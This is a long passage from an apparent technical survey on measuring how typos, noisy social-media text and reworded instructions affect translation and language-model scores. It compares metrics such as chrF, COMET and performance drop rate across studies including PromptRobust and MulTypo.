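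The language models did better on translation, where at least one of them beat the small model in three of the four directions. From German to English, Mixtral 8x7B averaged 0.82 with English prompts, while the small model scored 0.78. The larger Mixtral 8x22B averaged only 0.54 in the same test, partly because it often gave no usable answer, for example answering that both versions were faulty or that neither was.

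A robustness test that uses the one-way definition would miss some failures. If a typo causes a model to leave out half a sentence, the shortened paraphrase or translation still follows from the source, so it would count as acceptable.

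## Translation: measuring damage when many outputs are correct

If a harmless typo changes a sentiment label, one of the two labels must be wrong, but a translation can change without getting worse. Suppose that misspelling "doctor" as "doctro" in "The doctor was kind." only changes "freundlich" to "nett" in the German translation. The translation is still correct, but a tester who counts changed outputs would record a failure. A small change can also make a translation much worse, such as dropping the word "nicht" ("not"). The tester therefore has to score the quality of each translation, and any flaw in the score carries over into the measure of robustness.

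### chrF and COMET

chrF compares two texts by the character sequences they share. It takes every run of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. Precision, P, is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation, each averaged over the six lengths. The usual version combines them as

chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

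which gives recall more weight than precision.

If the reference is the single word "doctor" and the output is "doctro", the chrF score is 0.41. All six letters match, as do three of the five two-letter sequences, two of the four three-letter sequences and one of the three four-letter sequences, but nothing longer. The synonym "physician" shares only the letter "c" with the reference and scores 0.03. BLEU, which matches whole words, gives no credit to either. chrF's partial credit is useful in languages where a word has many endings, but it also makes a typo score far higher than a synonym.

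COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. It reads the source text, the translation and a reference, so it can reward a synonym that shares no letters with the reference's word. However, a COMET point has no plain meaning. As a rule of thumb, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, ignore differences of less than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. When two systems differ by about that much, they expect COMET and people to agree on the better one 75% to 80% of the time. A related model, COMETKiwi, works without a reference.

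### Comparing the damage with the edit

As with sentiment, a low score after an edit shows a weakness only if the edit preserved the meaning. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", an edit that should change the translation.

They therefore measure both sides. Source similarity, s, compares the edited source with the original. The relative loss, d, shows how much of the translation's score the edit destroyed:

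d = (score before − score after) / score before

If the score rises, d counts as 0. The loss is relative because some language pairs are easier and start from higher scores, so they have more to lose. The two parts add up to the attack's success:

success = s + d

A sum above 1 means that d is greater than 1 − s, so the output lost more meaning than the input did, as measured by the scores.

Michel and colleagues tried this on systems that translate into English. Their attack uses gradients, much as HotFlip does, to replace three words per sentence. One version could use any word in the vocabulary, and another had to choose from the ten words with the nearest vectors. A third could only swap letters within the original word to make a string outside the system's vocabulary, or repeat the last letter if no swap worked. The table shows the results for an LSTM that translates from French and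 treats each word as one token, with chrF used to score both the source and target sides.

| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Relative loss in output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the output most, but one of its edits turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?) into "construisant faire cela ?", where the first word means "building", so a correct translation no longer needs to contain "why". Letter swaps did almost as much damage to the output while changing the source much less, and they were the only edits whose sum consistently exceeded 1. A word-based system is vulnerable to them because it has no entry for a misspelled word. Two systems that split words into pieces were slightly more robust,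 with sums of 1.08 and 1.06 for French.

The same distinction matters in training. When Michel and colleagues trained the LSTM only on sentences with swapped letters, its relative loss under that attack fell from 0.236 to 0.157, and its chrF on clean French text stayed at about 55.6 out of 100. Training on the unrestricted edits lowered the clean score to 53.4 and gave no protection against letter swaps. Many sentences with unrestricted edits no longer matched their reference translations, so the model was trained on incorrect pairs.

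### How far to trust the sum

To choose a score, Michel and colleagues had people rate the similarity of 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones from 0 to 5. chrF correlated best with the ratings, at 0.586 in French and 0.497 in English. The correlations were 0.415 and 0.357 for BLEU, and 0.440 and 0.478 for METEOR, which also recognises word stems and synonyms. chrF's lead over METEOR in English was too small to be significant. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. That may be good enough for an average over thousands of sentences, but it is weak evidence about a single sentence.

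chrF may favour letter swaps, just as it favoured "doctro" over "physician". Michel and colleagues partly concede this. When they measured source similarity with METEOR instead, nearest-word edits scored higher than letter swaps in Czech and German, though not in French. They reply that chrF agreed with human ratings better than METEOR did, even on nearest-word edits. But chrF's correlation with the French ratings was 0.606 for those edits and only 0.383 for letter swaps, so it predicts human ratings least well for the edits it scores highest. Part of that gap may arise because sentences with swapped letters are all fairly similar to their originals, which leaves less variation to predict. METEOR is also biased, because it treats a misspelled word as a different word.

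The relative loss is also flawed, because with only one reference, a chance match can hide real damage. Michel and colleagues show an attack that misspelled two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969." The system's output changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The month is missing, yet the relative loss is 0 because the reference happens to begin with "This is".

Counting gains as 0 causes the opposite error. Suppose an edit changes only the wording of the translations, so that half of them score 10% higher and half 10% lower. The average relative loss is then 5%, although the translations are no worse on average.

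### From broken to barely affected

The belief that translation systems can't cope with noise goes back to *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, a 2018 paper by Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk. Many researchers responded by adding noise to the training data or by designing systems that read text as single characters or as images. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) asked whether newer systems still needed these methods.

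Peters and Martins put typos into between 10% and 100% of the words in FLORES sentences and translated them with four systems. OPUS is a family of small models, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB is a single model for 202 languages. Tower is a language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general one. For each system and type of typo, they fitted a straight line to the fall in COMET as the share of words with typos rose. The slope is the number of COMET points the system would lose if every word had a typo. They gave COMET the clean source sentence so that the typos couldn't also affect the scoring. These are the results from English to French.

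| System | Clean COMET | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text, the four systems score within about a point of each other. With letters swapped in half the words, the lines predict a loss of 36 points for OPUS and 2 for GPT-3.5. None of the open models was trained specifically to be robust to typos.

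GPT-3.5's advantage depends on the language. From Korean to English, its slope for swapped letters was −20.9, hardly better than NLLB's −22.9.

Model size and the number of languages don't fully explain the improvement. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did about as well as the 3.3-billion one in the table. Peters and Martins do not settle what caused the improvement.

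Tokenisers don't explain much of the difference in robustness either. When every English word had a wrong key, the average number of tokens per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's tokeniser split the noisy words into slightly fewer pieces, but the model's slope was nine times flatter. In Korean, Tower's tokeniser cuts even clean words into more than six pieces, so a typo leaves more of the sequence intact. By one measure of overlap, half of Tower's tokens stayed the same when letters were swapped, compared with 22% for OPUS and 40% for GPT-3.5. Yet Tower lost more points than GPT-3.5 on this noise, and about as many as it did when translating from German or French.

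When translating from French into English, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the noise increased. GPT-3.5 also preserved most of the meaning, but NLLB's quality fell considerably, with a slope of −20.8 for swapped letters. NLLB's readers could therefore get a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning and no sign of the error.

### Real messages instead of artificial typos

The slopes come from far heavier noise than people produce. In MTNT, a set of Reddit posts with professional translations, only about 2.2% of the English words are misspelled. If the linear trends hold at that level, swapped letters would lower OPUS's score by 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by only 0.1.

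Translating the posts themselves from English to French, OPUS scored 77.5, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 is 3.8 points, compared with 1.1 on clean FLORES sentences. Misspellings could account for roughly half of that increase, and slang and unfamiliar topics probably explain the rest. Extra training on Reddit posts raised OPUS to 79.4, which also suggests that the kind of text matters.

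MTNT has no corrected versions of its posts, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of errors. Peters and Martins therefore used MultiLexNorm, which pairs social media messages, mostly tweets, with versions that people have cleaned up. MultiLexNorm has no reference translations, so they compared each system's translation of the raw message with its translation of the clean one. They used BLEU to measure how similar the two translations were in wording, and COMETKiwi to estimate how much worse the translation of the raw message was. The German-to-English results show why both measures are needed.

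| System | Similarity of wording (higher is more stable) | Loss of quality (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 75.4 | 4.04 |
| NLLB | 75.8 | 2.70 |
| Tower | 74.6 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1 | 1.32 |

Tower's wording changed the most, but its quality fell only about half as much as OPUS's. A tester who measured only stability would therefore have ranked Tower last.

Correcting the source before translating it helps weak systems far more than strong ones. When at least half of the words had typos, a large neural spelling corrector restored more than 40 COMET points for OPUS but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. On the English Reddit posts, it lowered all four systems' scores by at least one point. In a sentence-by-sentence check with Tower, it improved 29% of the translations and harmed 35%. The posts contained so few spelling mistakes that fixing them didn't make up for the errors the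 corrector introduced.

All these systems are now old; the GPT-3.5 version dates from November 2023. Current models may well have flatter slopes, but this is inferred from the trend, not measured. More recently, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports losses from typos across a set of tasks that includes translation. Developers are still working on robustness, as the full title of *Hy-MT3* (2026) indicates, and *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for difficult source texts.

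### Testing without a reference translation

Reference translations are expensive, and a system may have seen the public ones in training. Metamorphic testing is one way to do without them. It checks a relation that has to hold between several outputs instead of comparing one output with the right answer (*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, 2026). In a simple case, swapping the two sentences of a paraphrase pair should not change the model's answer. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) applies the method to translation with a tool called Purity, which checks that a phrase has much the same translation wherever it appears.

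1. Find the noun phrases in a sentence with a grammar parser, and discard very short and very long ones.
2. Pair each phrase with the whole sentence, and with any longer noun phrase that contains it.
3. Translate both members of the pair separately.
4. Count the words in the phrase's translation that are missing from the longer text's translation. In Chinese, each character counts as a word. Report the pair if the count is above a threshold.

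In one case, the translation of "chummy bilateral talks" contained two Chinese characters that were missing from the translation of the longer text, where the system had left out "chummy". In another, Bing Microsoft Translator translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly on its own, but when the phrase followed "Holmes in", the translation meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie.

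The test changes only the text around the phrase, so it measures robustness to context. The failures are hard to excuse because the inputs contain no typos or odd grammar and the phrase comes from a published news article.

He et al. ran Purity on 200 English sentences from CNN, using Google Translate and Bing to translate them into Chinese. With a threshold of 0, Purity reported 420 pairs, of which 331 (79%) contained a real error. Most false alarms occurred because a word had two correct translations, which also causes problems for reference-based scores. Raising the threshold to 2 allows for such differences. At that setting, Purity reported 122 pairs, of which 115 (94%) contained a real error.

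The higher threshold also misses many errors. Of the 620 pairs, 498 passed at a threshold of 2, but the lower threshold had already exposed errors in 216 of those (43%). Passing the test therefore does not show that a pair is correct. The test also cannot catch a phrase that a system mistranslates in the same way every time.

Other metamorphic tests find different errors. He et al. compared Purity with two tools that replace one word in a sentence and check whether the rest of the translation stays much the same. Each tool found faulty translations that the other two missed: 207 for Purity, and 155 and 88 for the others. Only 14 were found by all three. The count from any one of these tools depends mostly on the relation that tool checks, so it is a poor estimate of how often a system fails.

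### Should a translation repair the source?

The typo tests rely on the assumption that "The doctro was kind." has the same best translation as the clean sentence. It is less clear that a stretched word like "gooooaaal" or an abbreviation like "LOL" should be translated the same way as its standard form. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions for four sets of social media translations and found twelve features of informal text that translators had to handle. The table shows some of them. "Equivalent" means the translator uses a similar device in the other language, such as the French "MDR" for "LOL".

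| Feature | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | repair | repair | repair | repair |
| Stretched words | repair | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |
| Abbreviations ("gonna", "u") | repair | repair | repair | equivalent |
| Acronyms ("LOL") | repair if natural | repair if natural | equivalent | equivalent |
| Unusual punctuation | repair | copy | copy | copy |

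All four sets correct spelling, so the usual assumption holds for accidental typos. The sets differ on features that writers choose on purpose. PFSMB and RoCS-MT follow the same policy for only five of the twelve features, so a translation that would match the reference in one set can differ from the reference in the other.

Nishimwe and colleagues gave three language models the instructions of each set. The instructions affected Gemma 2 9B the most. Its COMET score on MMTC rose by up to about nine points, mainly because it began keeping the usernames at the start of tweets. For one French tweet about not needing to watch a match, it first wrote "No need to even watch the game". With the instructions, it kept the username but wrote "no even need to watch the game". The English got worse, but the score rose from 78.4 to 91.6.

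Instructions about style didn't make Gemma better at interpreting errors in the source text. It translated "stoplé", a phonetic spelling of the French for "please", as "stopped" with or without the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate offensive messages, and a refusal scores zero. On PFSMB, refusals rose from 3% to as much as 8% when the prompt included instructions to preserve swearing. An average that includes those zeros reflects both the model's content policy and its ability to read informal text.

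COMETKiwi scores translations without a reference, and its scores hardly varied between most of the instructions. But on most of the sets it gave its lowest scores to outputs that followed PFSMB's rules, the least standard of the four, so style affects its scores too. Nishimwe and colleagues suggest using several references with different degrees of informality, or telling both the model and the scorer which style to aim for. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) takes a similar approach to slang, using a list of acceptable renderings, 6.6 per term on average, to check whether the slang survives in translation.

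The case against automatic repair goes further in Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*. A language learner may want a translation that shows the mistakes in a sentence, a poet may have chosen an odd word order for its rhythm, and "the man bit the dog" means what it says, however unlikely it is. They rearranged the words of English sentences in 16 ways, translated the results with OPUS models into seven languages, and compared two scores:

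robustness = similarity of the translation to the original reference

faithfulness = similarity of the translation to the reference rearranged in the same way

Suppose the reference translation of "The dog bit the man." is "Der Hund biss den Mann." Swapping the nouns in both sentences gives "The man bit the dog." and its correct translation, "Der Mann biss den Hund." A system that still answers "Der Hund biss den Mann." gets a perfect score for robustness, although it has mistranslated the new sentence. Chen and colleagues call this an obstinate failure.

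Robustness was higher than faithfulness on average for every language and every kind of rearrangement. Parthasarathi and colleagues conclude that the systems tend to restore the normal word order. That would be a fault when nouns have been swapped. Low faithfulness is weaker evidence of a fault when all the words have been reversed, because there is no agreed way to translate such an ungrammatical sentence, and reversing the German reference is only one possibility. The OPUS models, which Peters and Martins found very fragile when letters changed, were comparatively insensitive to changes in word order.

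### Errors in the instruction

In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) imitated the mistakes that language learners and hurried users make when they ask for a translation, whereas Zhu and colleagues searched for instructions that cause failures. They added these mistakes to four instructions, left the source text and language names intact, and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

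The correlation between the translation score and the instruction's similarity to its clean version was 0.77 for random letters, 0.75 for phonetic misspellings such as "Tranzlate thees", 0.49 for more ordinary spelling mistakes and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. The correlations measure how consistently scores fell as the errors got worse, but not how far they fell. For one instruction, simpler phrasing went with better scores.

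Schmidtová and colleagues read the outputs and found that the translations themselves often hadn't changed much. The scores fell mainly because the models added text, such as an introduction, a copy of the source or an attempt to correct the user's instruction. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores usually reflected worse translations, at least while the instruction was still readable. Several models translated correctly even when the instruction was gibberish, presumably because the language names and the source text made the task obvious.

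More errors also led to more output in the wrong language, which COMET doesn't reliably detect. It may give a high score to a Russian translation that is useless to a reader who asked for Ukrainian, yet a harmless introduction lowers the score.

### Text around the translation

A short calculation shows how much harmless text can matter. Suppose a model's translation matches the reference perfectly, but after a typo in the instruction it adds an introduction of the same length. Recall stays at 1 and precision falls to about one half, so chrF falls from 1 to

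5 × 0.5 × 1 / (4 × 0.5 + 1) = 0.83

The tester would record a relative loss of 17%, although the translation is identical.

Such additions are common. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) collected translations of 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs from 12 open models, using up to three instructions per model. The first only labels the text with the names of the languages, the second asks for a translation, and the third asks for the translated text and nothing else. The table shows how often four of the models added explanatory text or used the wrong language.

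| Model | Labels only | Request to translate | Request for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) also found the cleanest output when the instruction asked only for the target text. A few added words in the instruction can therefore greatly change a score meant to measure translation.

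Some of the remaining 3% or so may be false alarms, because Qian and Scherrer's detector flags any output that contains phrases such as "please", "if you" or "you can", which also occur in good English translations. They acknowledge this risk. They don't measure how much the extra text changes BLEU, chrF or COMET scores, so it is unknown how much it distorts published results.

Removing the extra text afterwards is harder than detecting it. The best method, prompting a large Qwen model to extract the translation, recovered exactly the expected text in 52% of 1,100 real examples. Exact matching is strict, so some of the other 48% may have been acceptable. A second model, Aya, reworded about 40% of the translations that were already clean. If a tester used Aya to clean outputs before scoring them, some of the measured damage would come from the cleaning.

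## Comparing scores across tasks

If a typo lowers a model's chrF in translation by 17% and its accuracy on film reviews by 5%, that doesn't show the model is less robust at translation. The two percentages come from different scores, and a typo in a review doesn't remove the same amount of useful information as a typo in a sentence to translate.

### The performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues proposed a common unit for such comparisons in PromptRobust, which they first called PromptBench. The performance drop rate is the share of the original score that an edit removes:

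performance drop rate = 1 − (score with the edited instruction / score with the clean instruction)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 25%. The formula matches Michel and colleagues' relative loss, except that when the score rises, the rate is negative and their relative loss is 0. The score is accuracy for classification, F1 for reading comprehension and BLEU for translation.

In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues ran seven attacks on instructions for 13 datasets. The table shows the average performance drop rates for sentiment (SST-2), duplicate detection (QQP and MRPC) and translation (IWSLT 2017 talks and United Nations documents). Because the attacks change only the instruction, a high rate on SST-2 doesn't show that a model has trouble with misspelled reviews.

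| Attack on the instruction | SST-2 | QQP | MRPC | IWSLT | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (letters) | 25% | 30% | 37% | 8% | 6% |
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 18% | 22% | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| TextFooler (words) | 35% | 31% | 37% | 27% | 15% |
| BertAttack (words) | 34% | 33% | 42% | 12% | 10% |
| CheckList (adds a random string) | 22% | 18% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| StressTest (adds "and true is true" or similar) | 15% | 6% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
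| Rewording by way of another language | 28% | 40% | 39% | 18% | 15% |

Word swaps lowered scores the most over all 13 datasets. Zhu and colleagues give the average drop as 33% in their results but 39% in their introduction. Some of the edits changed what the instruction asked for. One told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" instead of choosing between them. When Zhu and colleagues removed the instructions that human reviewers had rejected, the drop for reworded QQP instructions shrank from 40% to 30%.

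The averages in the table cover different models, which is the main reason translation looks like the most robust task. Vicuna and Llama 2 had some of the highest rates on the classification tasks, but Zhu and colleagues didn't attack them on translation because their output there was meaningless. GPT-4 also differs from the other models because it received instructions that the attacks had found for ChatGPT. The next table compares the average over all the models with the average over the three that faced their own attacks on every task.

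| Dataset | All models tested | T5, UL2 and ChatGPT only |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 26% | 8% |
| QQP | 26% | 9% |
| MRPC | 31% | 15% |
| IWSLT | 13% | 15% |
| UN | 7% | 10% |

For the same three models, the rate is lowest on sentiment and highest on the IWSLT talks. The translation figures are imprecise because each set has only about 100 sentences spread over six language directions.

Another weakness of the performance drop rate is that it can be much higher for a model that loses fewer correct answers, if that model had fewer to begin with. Vicuna's average accuracy on SST-2 was 21% before any attack. Guessing would give about 50%, so Vicuna must often have given no usable label. Its drop rate was 83%, compared with 24% for Llama 2, which started at 90%. On these averages, Vicuna lost about 17 percentage points and Llama 2 about 22.

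Unusable labels probably also explain GPT-4's most extreme result, an accuracy of 0% on AdvGLUE's sentiment sentences after BertAttack edited the instruction. With the unedited instruction, its accuracy was 64% on those sentences and 96% on ordinary ones. Random guessing would still be right about half the time. Zhu and colleagues mention replies such as "None of the above choices", which count as errors whether or not the model could identify the sentiment.

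The models date from 2022 and 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. Comparing rates across tasks would raise the same problems with newer models.

### How the scale changes the ranking

Consider two invented tasks. In one, the model chooses between two labels, and typos lower its accuracy from 95% to 90%. In the other, it chooses among four answers, and typos lower its accuracy from 80% to 75%. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's scale, on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, corrects both for chance:

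corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With two labels, 95% becomes 0.90 and 90% becomes 0.80. With four answers, 80% becomes 0.73 and 75% becomes 0.67.

| Measure of the loss | Two labels, 95% to 90% | Four answers, 80% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 5 |
| Performance drop rate | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Performance drop rate, corrected for chance | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Growth in the number of errors | 100% | 25% |

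The model is equally robust in both tasks by the first measure, more robust in the two-label task by the second, and more robust in the four-answer task by the other two. All four calculations are correct, but they suit different purposes. A business that pays for each mistake might care about percentage points, while someone who wants to know how much of its skill the model keeps when the inputs change would correct for chance.

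When the labels are unbalanced, the correction also requires choosing a baseline. In QQP, a program that picks either label at random scores 50%, and one that always answers "no" scores 63%. A fall from 90% to 85% is a corrected loss of 12.5% with the lower baseline and 18.5% with the higher one. The correction also fails for a model that doesn't always return a label. Vicuna's 21% on SST-2 becomes −0.58, and a percentage loss from a negative score is meaningless.

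Translation has no obvious guessing rate, but the choice of score matters even more. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) matched differences in translation scores by how often human raters would agree about which system was better. A difference of 2.34 BLEU was about as reliable as a difference of 0.56 COMET. Suppose a system starts at 30 BLEU and 85 COMET, and typos lower its scores by those amounts. Its performance drop rate is 7.8% in BLEU and 0.7% in COMET. The two-label task has a rate of 5.3%, so translation looks less robust than that task when scored with BLEU and much more robust when scored with COMET.

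This conversion is rough because it comes from comparisons between systems, not between clean and damaged inputs. More fundamentally, a percentage loss makes sense only if a score of zero means that nothing of value is left. That is true of the number of correct answers, but not clearly true of a learned score such as COMET. The COMET slopes that Peters and Martins measured can therefore be used to compare systems translating the same sentences, but not to compare a loss in translation quality with a loss of accuracy in sentiment.

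### Equal typo rates, unequal damage

Even a perfect common scale would leave a difference in the inputs. Suppose typos make each word unreadable with a probability of 10%, and consider three texts:

- A film review contains three words that each reveal the sentiment, and any one of them is enough. The model loses the information it needs only if all three are damaged, which has a probability of 0.1%.
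- A paraphrase pair depends on two words, and the model needs both. The probability that at least one is damaged is 19%.
- A sentence to translate has 20 words, and the model needs them all. The probability that at least one is damaged is 88%.

The typo rate is the same for all three tasks, but the probability of losing something essential varies by a factor of nearly 900. Scoring hides much of this difference, and can give paraphrase and translation similar losses even though their exposure to the noise is very different. If the paraphrase model guesses whenever it lacks a word it needs, it still gets half of those pairs right, so its accuracy falls by about 10 points. If the translation score gives equal credit for each word, the score falls by about 10%, since on average two of the 20 words are damaged.

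Using a fixed number of typos instead of a fixed rate creates the opposite problem. If a text has one decisive word, a single typo has a 5% chance of hitting it in a 20-word text but only a 0.5% chance in a 200-word text. The example exaggerates the damage, since models can process many misspelled words correctly, but the shorter text is still more exposed.

### MulTypo

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares several tasks under one kind of noise. It introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing mistakes in 12 languages. The tester sets a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos, then adds them one at a time.

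1. **Choose a word.** The probability is proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one. MulTypo skips numbers, including number words such as "three", and halves a word's weight after each typo.
2. **Choose a position.** The first letter never changes, and later letters are more likely to change than earlier ones.
3. **Choose an error.** Deleting a letter, replacing one and swapping two each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting one has a probability of 15.25%. Replacements and insertions use the keys immediately to the left and right on that language's keyboard. Swaps involve only letters typed with different hands.

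MulTypo could turn "doctor" into "doctro" but not "dotcor", because touch typists type "o" and "r" with different hands but type both "c" and "t" with the left.

To test whether MulTypo's typos look natural, the researchers showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences with typos, half from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that ignored keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the simpler program scored 6.6. Nine of the 15 judges for Georgian were not well placed to tell, because they had only a basic knowledge of the language. People also found sentences less natural as the typo rate rose.

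The researchers then tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, and half were their instruction-tuned versions. The tasks were inference between two sentences, reading comprehension, knowledge questions, mathematical word problems and translation. Unlike PromptRobust, this study left the instruction clean and put typos in the test items, at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

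At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' score on inference barely changed, and even the OLMo models lost less than 10 points at 70%. On the mathematical problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate, while Gemma's had already fallen from about 48% to 33% at a rate of 40%. The researchers conclude that typos harm reasoning more than classification. This is plausible because a word problem usually requires several facts from the text, and misreading one can make the final answer wrong.

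At high typo rates, however, the size and even the direction of this difference depend on the scale. The paper gives exact scores for Gemma 3 4B in four languages in its comparison of typo generators.

| Task | 10% typos | 70% typos | Points lost | Performance drop rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 55.8% | 43.2% | 12.6 | 23% | 56% |
| Mathematics | 53.8% | 38.8% | 15.0 | 28% | 28% |

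Inference has three possible answers, so a guess is right about a third of the time, while a guessed number almost never solves a mathematical problem. After correcting for chance, this model lost twice as large a share of its ability in inference as in mathematics. Its inference score held up well at 10% typos but fell to 43% at the highest typo rate, which is not far above guessing.

Translation from English held up better than translation into English, but the direction itself may not be the cause. The typos are in the source text, so the direction also determines which language contains them. Across all tasks, a typo rate of 10% lowered the Qwen models' average score by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. The researchers favour this explanation. The two directions also produce output in different languages, so their scores aren't on quite the same scale.

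More worked examples raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models but didn't reduce the loss from typos. In PromptRobust, by contrast, adding three examples cut the average performance drop rate from 33% to 21%. These results are compatible because examples can show a model what to do when the instruction is garbled, but can't restore a fact missing from a garbled question.

### Real errors

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected mistakes that people had corrected on Wikipedia by comparing successive versions of articles and keeping pairs of words that differed by one character. This gave them 9,370 pairs for English and between 3,300 and 15,000 for each of five other languages. They put these errors into test sets by replacing up to a fifth of the words in each text, with a maximum of four.

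The nine models had between 0.2 and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one on clean data for each task. Accuracy fell by about five points in inference, but by less than one point in intent classification (identifying what a speaker wants from a spoken command). Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater length of the inference inputs. In both tasks, about 14% of the English words contained errors, but inference items averaged nearly four errors each and commands averaged 1.3.

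Length may well matter, but the gap between the tasks also depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. For the largest model, average accuracy fell from 87.25% to 82.88% in inference and from 99.01% to 98.67% in intent classification, so the number of errors grew by 34% in both tasks. Across all nine models, errors grew by 14% to 44% in inference and by 24% to 58% in intent classification. By that measure, intent classification is no more robust than inference, although its error growth is based on a handful of extra mistakes per language.

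Their third task was finding the names of people, places and organisations. Wikipedia's edit history contains few misspelled names, so they used artificial keyboard errors instead. Comparing this task with the other two therefore mixes real and synthetic noise. Comparing drops in F1 points also makes the largest model, mT5 13B, look more robust than it should. Its F1 fell by 1.9 points from 45.2 and that of a multilingual BERT by 3.9 points from 90.2, so both lost 4.3% of their original score.

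Results can vary more within one task than between tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on intent classification without training them for it. The analysis focuses on the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text, because changes in a score close to guessing are mostly noise. Among the competitive models, random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in the least affected model and by 6.9 to 26 points in the others. Qwen2-7B, which had the highest accuracy on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B. Each model was tested with only one random set of typos on 500 commands, so the exact losses are uncertain. Most are still much larger than the loss of less than one point reported by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. The robustness of intent classification to typos therefore depends on the model's training,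 the list of possible intents and the typos used.

### Does synthetic noise predict real noise?

The MulTypo researchers put errors from the same Wikipedia collection into their own test sets and gave them to Gemma 3 4B.

| Task and typo rate | MulTypo | Wikipedia errors | Generator without a keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 10% | 55.8 | 57.7 | 56.3 |
| Knowledge questions, 10% | 43.4 | 37.8 | 35.7 |
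| Mathematics, 10% | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| Inference, 70% | 43.2 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Knowledge questions, 70% | 31.3 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| Mathematics, 70% | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

In mathematics, MulTypo had almost exactly the same effect as the Wikipedia errors at a rate of 10%, but a much smaller effect at 70%. At 70%, MulTypo did the least damage of the three error sources in all five tasks, although the paper describes its damage as generally between that of the other two. One possible reason is that some errors in the Wikipedia collection replace a word with a different one, which can change the meaning of a question. MulTypo also protects numbers, which matter most in mathematics.

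Hardly anyone misspells 70% of their words, so the 10% rate is more relevant to everyday use. Even at that rate, scores on knowledge questions differ by more than five points between MulTypo and the Wikipedia errors. The choice of noise can also change how far apart two tasks seem. When the rate rose from 10% to 70%, the mathematics score fell by 28% and the inference score by 23% with MulTypo, compared with 69% and 33% with the Wikipedia errors.

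The Wikipedia errors are only partly natural. People made the mistakes, but a program set their placement and number. Real writers make more mistakes in some words and situations than in others, and they may correct those that make a sentence unreadable.

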